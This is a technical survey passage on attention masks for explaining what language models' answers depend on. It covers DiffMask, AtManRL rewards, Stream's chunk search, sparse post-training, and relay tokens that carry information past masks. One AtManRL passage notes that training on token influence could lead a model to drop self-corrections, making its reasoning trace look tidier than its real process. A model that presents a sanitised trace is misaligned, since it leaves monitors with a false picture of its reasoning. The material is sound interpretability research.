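This approach to explaining language models dates back to 2020, when De Cao, Schlichtkrull, Aziz and Titov published *How Do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* They studied BERT, which reads text but does not write reasoning traces, on sentiment classification and question answering. Their method, DiffMask, uses hard-concrete gates to choose which input tokens to keep and replaces the rest with a learned placeholder vector. It looks for the smallest set of kept tokens that holds the change in output below a limit. During training, a multiplier similar to λ automatically gives more weight to preserving the output when it has changed too much.

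DiffMask trains a small additional network to predict the gates from BERT's hidden states, and uses the same network for all inputs instead of fitting a new mask to each text. De Cao and colleagues chose this approach because predicting a mask is much faster than searching for one, and because a search on a single text suffers from what they called hindsight bias. A search tries many masks and checks the output each time, so it can find that a token is dispensable even if the model did not treat it as irrelevant when processing the full text. A network that must predict the gates from hidden states can drop a token only if those states contain some indication that the token is dispensable.

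Masks fitted to a single trace lack this protection, but they need no training set and can adapt to that trace's details.

DiffMask also removes more of a token's influence than an attention mask on the answer rows does. It replaces the token's vector at the input, so BERT computes every hidden state without that token, whereas an answer-row mask leaves the trace's hidden states unchanged.

### AtManRL

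The fullest published example of mask fitting on reasoning traces is AtManRL, from April 2026. Höth and colleagues use the fitted mask as part of a reward to train a model to write reasoning that its answers rely on. AtManRL is named after AtMan, an earlier method that suppresses one token at a time, but it adjusts the suppression of all the trace tokens together.

The mask has an entry for each token in the trace, and the fit works as follows:

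1. Every entry starts at −0.4.
2. The method multiplies the entries by 10 and caps them at zero. It adds the results to the attention scores, so each trace token begins with a penalty of 4, and no token can receive a bonus.
3. The frozen model processes the trace and answer with this mask, and the method computes the cross-entropy on the answer tokens.
4. AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent, adjusts the entries to lower the loss. The method repeats this for 200 steps.

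Entries that help the answer should rise towards zero, which restores the token's normal visibility. Entries that make no difference should stay near −0.4. There is no explicit sparsity term, so nothing corresponds to λ. Instead, tokens start out suppressed and become more visible only if that lowers the loss.

This default is weaker than a penalty on each restored token. When several tokens would each help a little, nothing pushes the optimiser to restore only some of them. In a trace with thirteen repeated checks, it could restore many copies of the same result. The number of restored tokens also depends on the step size and on stopping after 200 steps. An entry must rise by 0.4 to become fully visible, an average of 0.002 per step.

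AdamW makes tokens harder to compare. It divides each entry's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, so the first step is about as large for a gradient of 0.0001 as for one of 0.1. A token with a tiny but consistent benefit can therefore rise almost as fast as a crucial one. AdamW also usually includes weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Zero usually means "no effect", but here it means "fully visible", so weight decay would slowly restore tokens even when restoring them doesn't reduce the loss. With a step size and decay rate of 0.01 each, an entry at −0.4 would drift only about 2% over 200 steps, to −0.392, but larger settings would increase the drift.

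The starting penalty may also be too weak to test a token. If the trace holds 90% of a head's attention and the question holds 10%, lowering every trace token's attention logit by 4 still leaves the trace with about 14%. That may be enough for the model to recover its answer without the optimiser restoring any tokens, so an entry that stays at −0.4 doesn't show that the token is unnecessary.

As in AtMan, the mask applies to all later rows, not only the answer rows. The fitted entries therefore reflect both direct reads and indirect routes through the hidden states, but not the text route.

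Masking all later rows also takes more computation. Each change to the mask alters the trace's hidden states, so the model has to process the whole trace again at every step. For a frozen model, calculating gradients takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so 200 steps are equivalent to about 400 forward passes. AtMan suppresses tokens one at a time and needs one pass for each, so it would have taken less computation on the traces of 100 to 250 tokens in these experiments. Fitting the mask takes less computation than AtMan once a trace exceeds about 400 tokens, and at any length it accounts for combinations of tokens, which AtMan does not.

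### The sign of the reward

After fitting the mask, Höth and colleagues convert it into a saliency reward, which is meant to be high when the answer relies on the trace. The formula as printed appears to do the opposite. It divides a fitted entry by its starting value of −0.4, so an entry that stayed at −0.4 scores 1, one that rose to −0.2 scores 0.5, and one that returned to zero scores 0. The highest scores therefore go to the tokens that the optimiser left suppressed, which the answer did not depend on.

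Subtracting the ratio from 1 would give the intended order. The sign matters because the paper trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several traces for the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Adding a constant to every reward does not affect this comparison, but reversing the sign makes training discourage the traces it would otherwise favour.

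The training results suggest that the experiments used the intended direction. Suppose the reward averages the scores over the trace and the mask restores only the final "19". The two versions would then rank a longer and a shorter trace in opposite orders:

| Trace | Tokens | Formula as printed | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 24 − 5 = 19 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
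| 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The printed version would reward padding, but the trained models wrote much shorter traces, which the reversed version would reward. This makes a misprint more likely than an error in the code, though other parts of the training could also have shortened the traces.

The last row of the table also shows a weakness in the intended reward. Under this kind of average, the ideal trace contains only the answer, because every token then matters even though there is no reasoning to read. The second part of the reward, which depends on whether the answer is correct, protects against this. A model that skips its working will fail more often on hard problems, though skipping it may not make the model less accurate on easy ones.

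### What training with the reward did

Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about three billion parameters, on school-level maths word problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU.

On GSM8K, the average trace was 186.6 tokens for the baseline and 104.4 with AtManRL, which is 44% shorter. Pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct, was 90.0% for the baseline and 89.6% for AtManRL. On MMLU, traces fell from 240.0 tokens to 129.5, or by 46%.

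On GSM8K, nearly half the text could be removed with almost no loss in pass@4. But pass@4 is lenient. A model with a 0.44 chance of solving each problem per attempt would score about 90, so the measure could miss changes in how reliably the model answers on its first try. Shorter traces are also weak evidence that the answer relies more on the reasoning, because a simple length penalty would shorten them too, whether or not the remaining words influenced the answer.

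Höth and colleagues accept that influence on the answer does not make a trace faithful, and they worry about how the reward could affect self-correction. If a model writes "4 × 6 = 26. No, 24. 24 − 5 = 19.", the "26" and the "No" may contribute little to the answer once the correct figure appears. A reward for influential tokens favours leaving such passages out. This could discourage the model from checking its work, or make the trace look tidier than the process that produced it. The abandoned attempts may be among the most informative parts for someone monitoring the model.

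In a revised abstract, in circulation by October 2026, Höth and colleagues report that both saliency and faithfulness depend strongly on trace length. They therefore trained baselines with a range of length penalties to show how much saliency and faithfulness a length penalty alone can achieve. They compared AtManRL with these baselines on three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Granite-3.3-2B and Phi-4-mini. Besides GSM8K and MMLU, they used ProofWriter, which tests logical deduction, and QuestBench, which tests whether a model can identify missing information.

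AtManRL scored 3.9 to 4.0 percentage points above the curve on saliency and 5.7 to 7.7 points above it on faithfulness. Its accuracy matched that of baselines with traces of similar length. These gains are modest, but they are better evidence than the earlier drop in length, because the comparison separates the effect of the mask-based reward from the effect of shorter traces.

The tests are also independent of the mask. For faithfulness, the revised study plants a hint and checks whether the trace mentions it. For saliency, it injects a mistake into the trace and counts how often the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test, in which a language model adds an error to the original trace and the model being tested then rewrites the rest. If the revised study follows that design, an early error can change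 the answer by changing the later text, an effect that a mask over fixed text can't capture. An improvement on this saliency test would then mean that training on the mask's narrower measure also improved a broader one.

The description of the mask also changed. The April abstract says it identifies tokens "crucial for producing correct answers", while the revised abstract refers to tokens needed to recover the model's own answer. These targets differ only when the model is wrong. Fitting the mask to the correct answer then means searching for tokens that could have led to that answer. To find what the model's answer depends on, the mask has to be fitted to the answer the model gave, which means searching for the tokens that support its mistake.

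### Fitting the answer rows alone

A mask that covers only the answer rows should take less computation to fit than AtManRL's. The trace's hidden states don't change when the mask does, so the model can process the question and trace once and store the resulting keys and values. Each optimisation step then runs only the answer positions, which is a tiny fraction of the computation for a trace of 5,000 tokens and an answer of 10.

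AI safety forums, where researchers often share small or failed experiments, do not appear to contain a report of anyone fitting a sparse attention mask to a reasoning trace by gradient descent. The sentence-selection task of Ivanova and colleagues has a similar purpose, but it concerns which text to keep. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a mask that is closer in method. It studies why filler text, such as counting or the digits of pi, can help a model with four-digit multiplication. In one test on Qwen3-235B, the researchers block the tokens of the correct answer from attending to the last stretch of filler and leave all other attention links unchanged. They choose the blocked span in advance, so the test can check whether the answer depends directly on that span but can't identify which tokens it depends on.

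Without published attempts, we don't know basic practical things, such as how often two fits on the same trace would keep the same tokens. If a trace ends by stating its result, an answer-row mask with a moderate λ will probably keep that statement and hide the rest, just as it kept "19" in the pens example. To learn more, a researcher could hide every statement of the final result from the answer positions before fitting the mask. The fit would then have to find other tokens that let the model recover the answer, although the hidden states at those tokens may already contain the result.

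## Finding masks by search in long traces, and training models to attend sparsely

A mask on the answer rows can show that the answer position attends to the "19" at the end of the pens trace, but not where the information in the hidden state at "19" came from. To show that, the mask must also cover the links between trace tokens, and their number grows with the square of the trace's length. On long traces, researchers have therefore either searched for the strongest links instead of fitting a mask, or retrained the model to use few links.

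### The cost of a gate for every link

For a text of 100,000 tokens, one head's table of attention weights has 10 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Gemma 3 4B, the small open-weight model that *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example, has 34 layers of eight heads each, so storing all 272 tables would take about 5.4 terabytes. (The paper gives 3.84, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) Models can still process texts this long because modern software computes each table piece by piece and never stores all of it. Anyone who wants to inspect or mask individual links loses this memory saving.

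Fitting the mask by gradient descent would take even more memory. About half of the entries are real links, since a position can't attend to later ones. One gate per link would mean about 1.4 trillion gates, roughly 340 times the number of model weights, and training with AdamW also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each gate. AtManRL avoids this by using one mask entry per token, which would need only 100,000 entries here. But all later positions share that entry, so it can't show which of them attend to the token.

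### How Stream searches

Stream adapts a method for running models faster, called hierarchically pruned attention or HiP. It works on chunks of text instead of single tokens. A chunk of 32 tokens is about a sentence, and one of 128 is about a paragraph. For each chunk, in each head, Stream looks for the k earlier chunks with the highest attention scores:

1. It divides the sequence into k equal stretches and cuts each stretch in half.
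2. In each half, it takes the first chunk that the current chunk may attend to and finds the highest score between any pair of tokens from the two. This score stands for the whole half.
3. It keeps the k halves with the highest scores and discards the others.
4. It cuts the remaining halves in two and repeats the comparison until each one is a single chunk.

A trace of 8,192 tokens has 256 chunks of 32 tokens. With k = 4, the search begins with stretches of 64 chunks and needs six rounds of eight comparisons, so a chunk near the end of the trace needs 48 comparisons instead of up to 256. Doubling the trace's length adds one round, so the total work slightly more than doubles, while the work of a full comparison would quadruple. Memory grows in proportion to length, because Stream stores only the k selected chunks for each chunk.

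This saving reduces accuracy, since one chunk has to represent a long stretch of text. HiP assumes that neighbouring tokens tend to get similar attention scores. In *A Training-Free Sub-Quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework with Hierarchically Pruned Attention*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) prove, for k = 1 and under this assumption, that the half whose central token scores higher is more likely to contain the best match. This guarantees only a better result than choosing at random. Their measurements also show that scores differ more as tokens get further apart, so the first rounds, which compare the longest stretches, should be the least reliable. If a trace mentions "24" once inside an unrelated passage, the search could discard the passage in the first round without scoring the "24".

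Keeping whole chunks is easier to justify. A follow-up, *Extending Language Model Context Up to 3 Million Tokens* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), examined one attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B on a 128,000-token text and found that about 75% of the 64-token chunks contained none of the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The difficulty is finding the right chunks. The follow-up introduces a new search for this, on the grounds that HiP's is a less accurate heuristic.

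### Testing whether the output survives

Stream uses the model's output only to choose k. It runs the model with masks at different values of k to find the smallest value at which the model still generates the same next two tokens as it does without masks. This binary search needs about log₂ k passes through the model, far fewer than the 200 optimisation steps in AtManRL.

Matching two tokens is a weak test by itself. If the model always picks its most probable token, a mask could lower that token's probability from 0.99 to 0.40 and still pass, as long as no other token became more probable. The two tokens may also be easy to predict from the last few words, and if they come from the middle of a trace, they aren't the final answer. Rosser and colleagues checked the two-token threshold and found that once two tokens matched, the model typically reproduced its entire output. This makes the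 test more credible, but studies of the final answer should still test the answer tokens themselves and measure their probabilities.

The masks also don't apply to the first three layers, because attention there is much less concentrated and pruning it damaged the model's performance. In those layers, any token can still pass information to any later token, so an unchanged output is weaker evidence that the kept chunks are sufficient.

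### What Stream found

Rosser and colleagues applied Stream to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on ten maths problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. In traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, Stream could prune 97% to 99% of the attention links without changing the next two tokens. The masks took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full attention tables.

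This doesn't mean the model could do without 97% of the *tokens*. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, the average position has about 5,000 earlier tokens to attend to. Keeping 1% of the links leaves it about 50 of them in each head, which is less than two chunks. But each head makes its own selection. In a model with 272 heads, such as Gemma 3 4B, these selections could add up to 13,600 tokens, more than enough to cover all 5,000. To find the tokens the model can do without, one would have to look for those that no head selected.

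The pruned masks still showed which chunks receive unusual amounts of attention from later text. These chunks are candidates for what Bogdan and colleagues call thought anchors. Chunks that set up the problem or gave the final answer consistently received the most attention. Rosser and colleagues suspect that position explains much of this, because heads often use the start of a text as an attention sink and chunks near the end attend strongly to their neighbours. Planning, expressions of uncertainty and self-checking also stood out in longer traces, as did active calculation in shorter ones. The findings are tentative because the heads that showed these patterns changed with trace length.

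The second test used RULER, a benchmark in which the model must retrieve a fact (the "needle") hidden in a long irrelevant text, so the right source is known in advance. With Gemma 3 1B and texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, Stream discarded 90% to 96% of the links and the model still produced two consecutive tokens of the needle. The attention maps of the most selective head clearly showed the link to the needle.

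Rosser and colleagues also compared a mask that allowed retrieval (k = 6) with one that didn't (k = 3) on a text of 1,000 tokens. The links present only in the larger mask suggest that the needle's information reached the output along two paths. One went through two chunks partway between the needle and the output, and the other through the last few chunks of the text. An answer-row mask would record only the last link of each path.

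A fixed k prunes later positions more heavily. With k = 4, a chunk with ten earlier chunks can attend to 40% of them, but a chunk with 300 can attend to only 1.3%. In the RULER experiments, retrieval failed for some needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the fixed k and suggest letting k vary with position. A fixed k is awkward for studying reasoning traces because the answer comes last.

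### Strong links and useful links

Stream ranks links by attention score, so it doesn't look for the smallest set of links that preserves the answer. Suppose a head gives three chunks weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third contains a number the answer needs. Stream preserves the answer only when k reaches 3, and it then keeps all three chunks. A mask fitted by gradient descent could keep the third alone. Stream can also leave out a chunk that contains useful information, because a smaller k may be enough to preserve the answer if the model recovers the same information from elsewhere.

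Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for Stream. It doesn't account for the residual stream or for the components that process each position separately. They also acknowledge that two matching tokens may not fully reflect the model's performance, that their code runs slower than they would like, and that Stream has not yet led to a new discovery. It may be best suited to narrowing down the candidates in a long trace before a more precise method tests them, though a fit that starts from Stream's selection can't recover anything the search wrongly discarded.

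### Training a model to use few links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model itself. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, they continue training an existing model until it can predict text almost as well as before with less than 1% of its attention links.

Each link from position i to position j gets a gate Aᵢⱼ. The gate is 1 with probability sigmoid(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ is the query and kⱼ the key, and 0 otherwise. The attention formula becomes

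[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)]V

where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Because the gates act after softmax, closing one link doesn't strengthen the others, and a head can close all its links and contribute nothing. This may explain why the sparse version of GPT-2 made almost no use of the first token as an attention sink in its later layers.

Training minimises the expected number of open links, which is the sum of all the gate probabilities, on the condition that the average cross-entropy loss stays at or below a limit τ:

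max over λ > 0, min over θ: Σ E|A| + λ(CE − τ)

Here λ multiplies the loss, whereas it multiplied the number of links in the earlier mask-fitting objective. As in DiffMask, λ rises when the loss exceeds τ and falls when the loss is below it. The important difference from fitting a mask to a frozen model is that θ stands for the model's own weights. The gates have no separate parameters, so training can change them only by changing the model's queries and keys.

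| Model | Parameters | Length of training texts | Loss before | Limit on loss | Links left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits, and OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In GPT-2, most heads at most positions attended to nothing. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with an 8,192-token context kept about 0.4% of its links open. It found a hidden fact in 91.9% of cases, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

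The limit applies to an average over all tokens, so a large increase in loss on a few tokens can be diluted, as it can in long answers. OLMo's limit allows the loss to rise by an average of 0.04 per token. If one token in every hundred accounted for the whole increase, its loss would rise by 4 and its probability would fall by a factor of about 55. The benchmark scores make such concentrated damage less likely but don't rule it out.

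Draye and colleagues wanted simpler circuits, meaning the sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. They ranked components by how much replacing each one's activity affected the prediction, then kept just enough of the top-ranked ones to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. The circuit for copying the next letter of a sequence had 61 heads in the ordinary GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

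Sparse attention can make information easier to trace. To complete "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", the sparse GPT-2 relied mainly on five heads that read from the position of "large" and wrote directly to the last position. The same analysis of the ordinary model identified more than forty heads. These tasks are far simpler than a reasoning trace, and Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour.

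### A mask for a different model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. Fine-tuning OLMo took 14 days on one high-end processor. For someone who wants to know what an existing model's answer depended on, a bigger problem is that the sparse model may compute the answer differently from the original.

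Draye and colleagues compared the two versions of GPT-2. On two tasks, 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same. But when they compared each sparse head's open links with an equal number of the strongest links in the corresponding ordinary head, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random. They conclude that the sparse model is not a pruned copy of the original. They don't consider this a failure, because they aimed to reorganise the computation into something simpler. Because the links differ so much, a developer who wanted to monitor a model through its sparse links would have to deploy the sparse model.

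*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) shows how far weights can adapt to a mask. The study trained a transformer with 31 million parameters together with small gates that learned which earlier tokens each position should attend to. A second version had random gates that never changed. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. The study also fitted gates to a model whose weights were already trained and frozen:

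| Model weights | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together with the gates | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| Trained first, then frozen | 37.29 | 46.86 |

With frozen weights, the choice of links mattered a lot. When the weights could adapt, the learned gates' advantage shrank to 2.2%. That advantage was also less than twice the spread across the three learned-gate runs, which was 0.60. The study calls this effect routing absorption. It suggests that the rest of the model compensates for bad gates because it has far more parameters than the gates do, though the experiments don't establish this as the cause.

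In the pens trace, for example, suppose a random mask lets the answer position attend to the final full stop but not to the "19" before it. During training, the model could learn to copy the result into the hidden state at the full stop. A mask showing that the answer depends on the link to the full stop would then be accurate. But the answer would depend on that link because the random mask forced the model to store the result there, not because the full stop was important without the mask.

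Another experiment in the study is relevant to methods such as Stream that keep the strongest links. The researchers trained new gates to imitate the attention of two models, one that had adapted to gates during training and one that had not. In both cases, the new gates accurately picked out the links with the highest attention. But when the gates blocked all the other links, perplexity was 601.6 for the adapted model and 48.6 for the ordinary one. Correctly identifying the strongest links therefore doesn't guarantee that they are enough to preserve the output.

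### How far a 31-million-parameter result carries

A model with 31 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the study tested only one type of gate and one length of training. It also includes a partial test on a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. With the weights frozen, perplexity was 31.6 higher with random gates than with learned ones. Letting two of the 28 attention layers adapt closed 59% of this gap, and letting eight adapt reduced it to 6.9. So the larger model also adapted to random masks, but the choice of links still mattered, because the remaining gap is large compared with the model's perplexity of about 10 with learned gates. The researchers trained the model for only 5,000 steps and didn't unfreeze all the layers, so it is unclear how small the gap would eventually become.

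The result doesn't transfer directly to the models of Draye and colleagues either. Their gates use the same queries and keys as attention, so there is no small separate component for the rest of the model to override. They also leave far fewer links open. A random mask that kept 0.4% of the links would rarely connect an answer to the one number it needed, which would probably be much harder to compensate for. The low overlap between the ordinary and sparse versions of GPT-2 shows that the weights reorganised the computation, but not that the positions of the open links are arbitrary. Training several sparse models from the same starting point and comparing their open links would help show whether those positions are arbitrary.

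Some large models now have sparse attention built in to save computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the indexer, that scores all earlier tokens for each position. According to *IndexCache* (2026), attention then covers only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. Training starts by fitting the indexer to the model's full attention with all other weights frozen, then continues on the whole model with the selection in place. The first stage gives the indexer a stable target, as the absorption study recommends, but the second lets the model's weights adapt to the indexer's selections. Such a model selects tokens as part of its normal operation, so researchers can record the selections without imposing a mask. The record will be uninformative on short traces, since a position with fewer than 2,048 earlier tokens can attend to all of them.

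Some evidence suggests that a trained selector in a large model favours relevant text. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) examined one layer of a model with a similar indexer on a needle-retrieval task. For the question's tokens, the selector chose 58% of the tokens on the line containing the needle, compared with an average of 22% across all lines. It therefore also selected much text that the answer didn't need. Replacing its choices with random ones and retraining the model would show how much those choices matter. The absorption study recommends this control for any method that learns which tokens to attend to.

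## How information reaches the answer around the mask

An answer-row mask does not stop trace tokens from attending to one another, so the tokens it keeps can carry information from the tokens it hides.

### What the mask strictly excludes

The tokens are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and hᵢ(ℓ) is the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ. Before the first layer, hᵢ(0) represents only the token xᵢ. Layer 1 lets position i attend to every earlier position, so hᵢ(1) depends on all the tokens from x₁ to xᵢ and on no later tokens. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, a hidden state in this kind of model is a function of the text up to and including its own token.

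Suppose an answer-row mask keeps a single trace token, xₖ. In layer 1, the answer position receives a value computed from hₖ(0), which contains xₖ alone. In layer 2, it receives a value computed from hₖ(1), which depends on every token up to xₖ. In a model with one layer, the mask would therefore hide exactly the tokens it blocks. **In a model with two or more layers, it strictly excludes only the tokens after the last one it keeps.**

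In a closely related result, Wang and colleagues prove that if a mask sets the attention scores between the answer tokens and some earlier text to minus infinity in every layer and head, the answer has no direct dependence on that text once the trace's hidden states are held fixed. The proof relies on attention being the only component that moves information between positions. But those hidden states can themselves depend on the blocked text, which is the question in the paper's experiments but could also be part of the trace.

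In the pens trace, "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19.", a mask that keeps only "19" fully excludes information from only one token, the full stop after it. The following invented numbers show how information from "24" still reaches the answer. In this example, attention copies each token's vector unchanged, and blocking a link doesn't alter the other scores. In layer 1, the position of "19" gives the two mentions of "24" a combined weight of 0.3, so its hidden state includes 0.3 of the vector for "24". In layer 2, without the mask, the answer position splits its weight equally between "24" and "19", so it receives 0.5 of the vector for "24" directly and 0.15 through "19". Blocking "24" removes the 0.5, but softmax then gives "19" the full weight, which doubles the amount arriving through "19" to 0.3.

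A mask could hide every number in the trace, keep one "=", and still preserve the answer. The model predicted "19" at the equals sign before that number, so by the last layers the hidden state at that equals sign must represent 19. If the result forms there by layer 25 of a 32-layer model, the answer position has seven layers left to read it.

Formatting tokens after the trace are a bigger problem. If the model writes a line break or "The answer is" after the marker that closes the trace, the marker is no longer the answer position. The answer can then attend to the marker, whose hidden states can contain information from any reasoning token. A mask that leaves the marker visible therefore doesn't strictly exclude any of the reasoning. The question's hidden states contain no information from the reasoning because the question comes before the trace.

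### How much one position can hold

*KV-Repurpose* (2026), a study of saving computation by reusing stored keys and values, gives a small example of this leakage. The researchers gave a model a prompt in which a family name came before a passage of text. They stored only the passage's keys and values, then reused them in a new prompt that asked about the passage. The model could occasionally reproduce the name, even though it was not in the passage. For this reason, the researchers keep user-specific text out of the prompts from which they generate reusable keys and values.

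In theory, one position can hold far more than a name. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts produce different hidden states at the last position, and that training preserves this property. The state at the closing marker would then identify the entire trace.

The model may not be able to use all of this information, though. Two traces that differ by one word a thousand tokens back may have nearly identical states at the marker, and the difference may be too small for later layers to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* similarly says that the hidden states determine the text uniquely, but that computing the text from them is difficult. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also says that the squeezing of many tokens' information into one vector is most severe at the last position. Given the theorem, we can't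 assume that a late token's hidden state is free of earlier text, but only experiments can show how much of that text reaches the answer.

### Counting the routes

Each layer lets information either stay at its position or jump to a later one. To reach the answer from a token d positions back, it must move forward d positions in total over L layers. One can picture the d positions as a row of dots, with L − 1 dividers that split them among the layers. The number of ways to place the dividers is the number of routes:

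C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A direct route covers the whole distance in one jump, which can happen in any of the L layers, so there are L direct routes.

The "6" in the pens trace is ten positions before the closing marker, where the model predicts its answer. In a four-layer model, C(13, 3) = 286 routes lead from "6" to the answer, and four of them are direct. A mask that hides only "6" from the answer position removes those four and leaves 282. A mask that hides everything except "19" from that position still leaves 55, all of which pass through "19". With 32 layers and a token 1,000 positions back, about 2 × 10⁵⁹ routes lead to the answer, and 32 of them are direct. These figures count all the heads in a layer as one, and counting them separately would give more routes.

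The counts say nothing about strength. Suppose information that stays in place passes through a layer unchanged, while each jump multiplies it by the attention weight on the link. For the "6" in the four-layer model, the routes then contribute as follows:

| Jumps | Routes | Total if every link has weight 0.01 | Total if every link has weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 4 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
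| 2 | 54 | 0.005 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 144 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 84 | under 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| All | 286 | 0.046 | 1.09 |

The four direct routes contribute 88% of the total when links are weak but 37% when links are ten times stronger, in which case most of the information arrives indirectly. Neither column describes an actual model, because real attention weights vary greatly from link to link and the layers transform the information as well as scaling it.

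*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a more general result. The final prediction's sensitivity to an input token depends on the sum of the weighted paths between them. The last token has only one path, staying in place at every layer, while the number of paths grows quickly for earlier tokens. Under certain assumptions about the attention weights and normalisation, the output of a model with infinitely many layers would depend only on the first token. Real models are far from that limit, but the result shows that indirect paths can in principle outweigh direct ones.

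### Cutting both routes in a vision-language model

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* provides the best measurements of how information gets around the mask. Leaving open either route from an earlier token to the answer, directly or through the tokens in between, kept over 90% of the correct answers, but blocking both kept only 25.3%.

The model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which has 36 layers. Each image was a strip of four panels, each showing a letter inside a shape. The prompt contained a question, such as "What is the letter inside the star?", and ended with "Answer:", so the colon was the answer position. The token under test was the name of the shape, eight positions before the colon. The seven tokens in between, none of which identifies the shape, were a question mark, five formatting tokens that end the user's turn and begin the model's, and the word "Answer".

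The researchers used 500 pairs of inputs, all of which the model answered correctly when nothing was blocked. With both routes blocked, 25.3% of its answers were still correct, about what it would get by choosing one of the four letters at random, so information about which shape the question named was apparently no longer reaching the answer. As a control, the researchers stopped all later positions from attending to the token just before the shape's name, and 99.9% of answers were still correct. The drop therefore came from blocking the shape's name in particular, and formatting tokens were carrying its information to the colon.

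What they carried was mostly not the word itself. By about layer 20, the hidden state at the shape's name contained a pointer to the matching panel. Sixteen heads at the colon, most of them in layers 19 to 23, then fetched the pointer. To find out where these heads got it, the researchers ran the model on a second input with a different image and question. They let the sixteen heads read values from that second run and checked whether the answer moved to the panel its pointer indicated:

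| Tokens whose values came from the second run | Answers that moved |
|---|---|
| The shape's name only | 47.3% |
| The question mark only | 9.9% |
| Any other single token | at most 0.2% |
| All the text tokens before the colon | 87.5% |

The combined effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, so several tokens carry the pointer jointly. Testing one relay token at a time would miss most of them.

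A second experiment in the same study is even clearer, because the model could only have got the information from one place. The letter appears in the image and nowhere in the text:

| Positions blocked from the image | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| The colon, in every head | 98.5% |
| The tokens between the shape's name and the colon | 96.4% |
| Those tokens, plus 32 heads at the colon | 2.6% |

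The 32 heads are the ones that normally read the letter from the panel. An answer-row mask that hid the whole image would preserve nearly every answer. The answer would still depend on the image, since the model can't name a letter it has had no access to. The in-between tokens had already read the letter, and the colon got it from them. The researchers also checked whether other heads at the colon had started reading the image instead, and found none.

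Blocking only those 32 heads at the colon kept 88.2% of the answers, fewer than blocking every head did. Perhaps the other heads, which could still attend to the image, brought in irrelevant content. Whatever the cause, an answer preserved under a large mask isn't guaranteed to be preserved under a smaller one.

The task is artificial, the distances are short, and the model writes no reasoning trace. Still, the model built a second route within only seven tokens, and a reasoning trace has hundreds or thousands.

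### A weaker case for relay tokens

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, use relay tokens to explain why a similar cut had only a partial effect. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B 250 yes/no problems, each with an image followed by a question. Blocking attention from the answer position to the question in all 36 layers lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%, while blocking a random stretch of text of the same size lowered it by 0.8 points. In their account, the punctuation and the closing instruction to answer yes or no already held the question's content, and the answer position read it from there. They state that the cut measures how much the answer position reads directly from the question, not its total access to the question's content.

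This account agrees with the experiments on the image strips, but the accuracy figures do little to support it. A model that ignored the question would still score about 50% on balanced yes/no problems, so the unmasked model was only about nine points above chance. The cut removed nearly two-thirds of that margin, and with 250 problems, the remaining three points above chance are within sampling error. A wider cut that also covered the relay tokens gave less clean results, and Abhinandan and colleagues report it only as corroboration.

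They also tried placing the question before the image. Blocking the answer position from the question made no significant difference, but blocking it from the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. They conclude that with this order the answer position takes information from the image and not the question. This is sound for information taken directly, but the image tokens now come after the question, so their hidden states can contain information from it. Abhinandan and colleagues show this by comparing the final-layer states at the image tokens for one image with two different questions. The cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.825 when the question came first and exactly 1 when it came last. So blocking the image may also have blocked part of the question's information, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

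### The marker that closes the trace

In a reasoning model, the marker that closes the trace is a natural candidate for a relay token. It comes after all the reasoning and appears in every response, so training could teach the model to collect results there.

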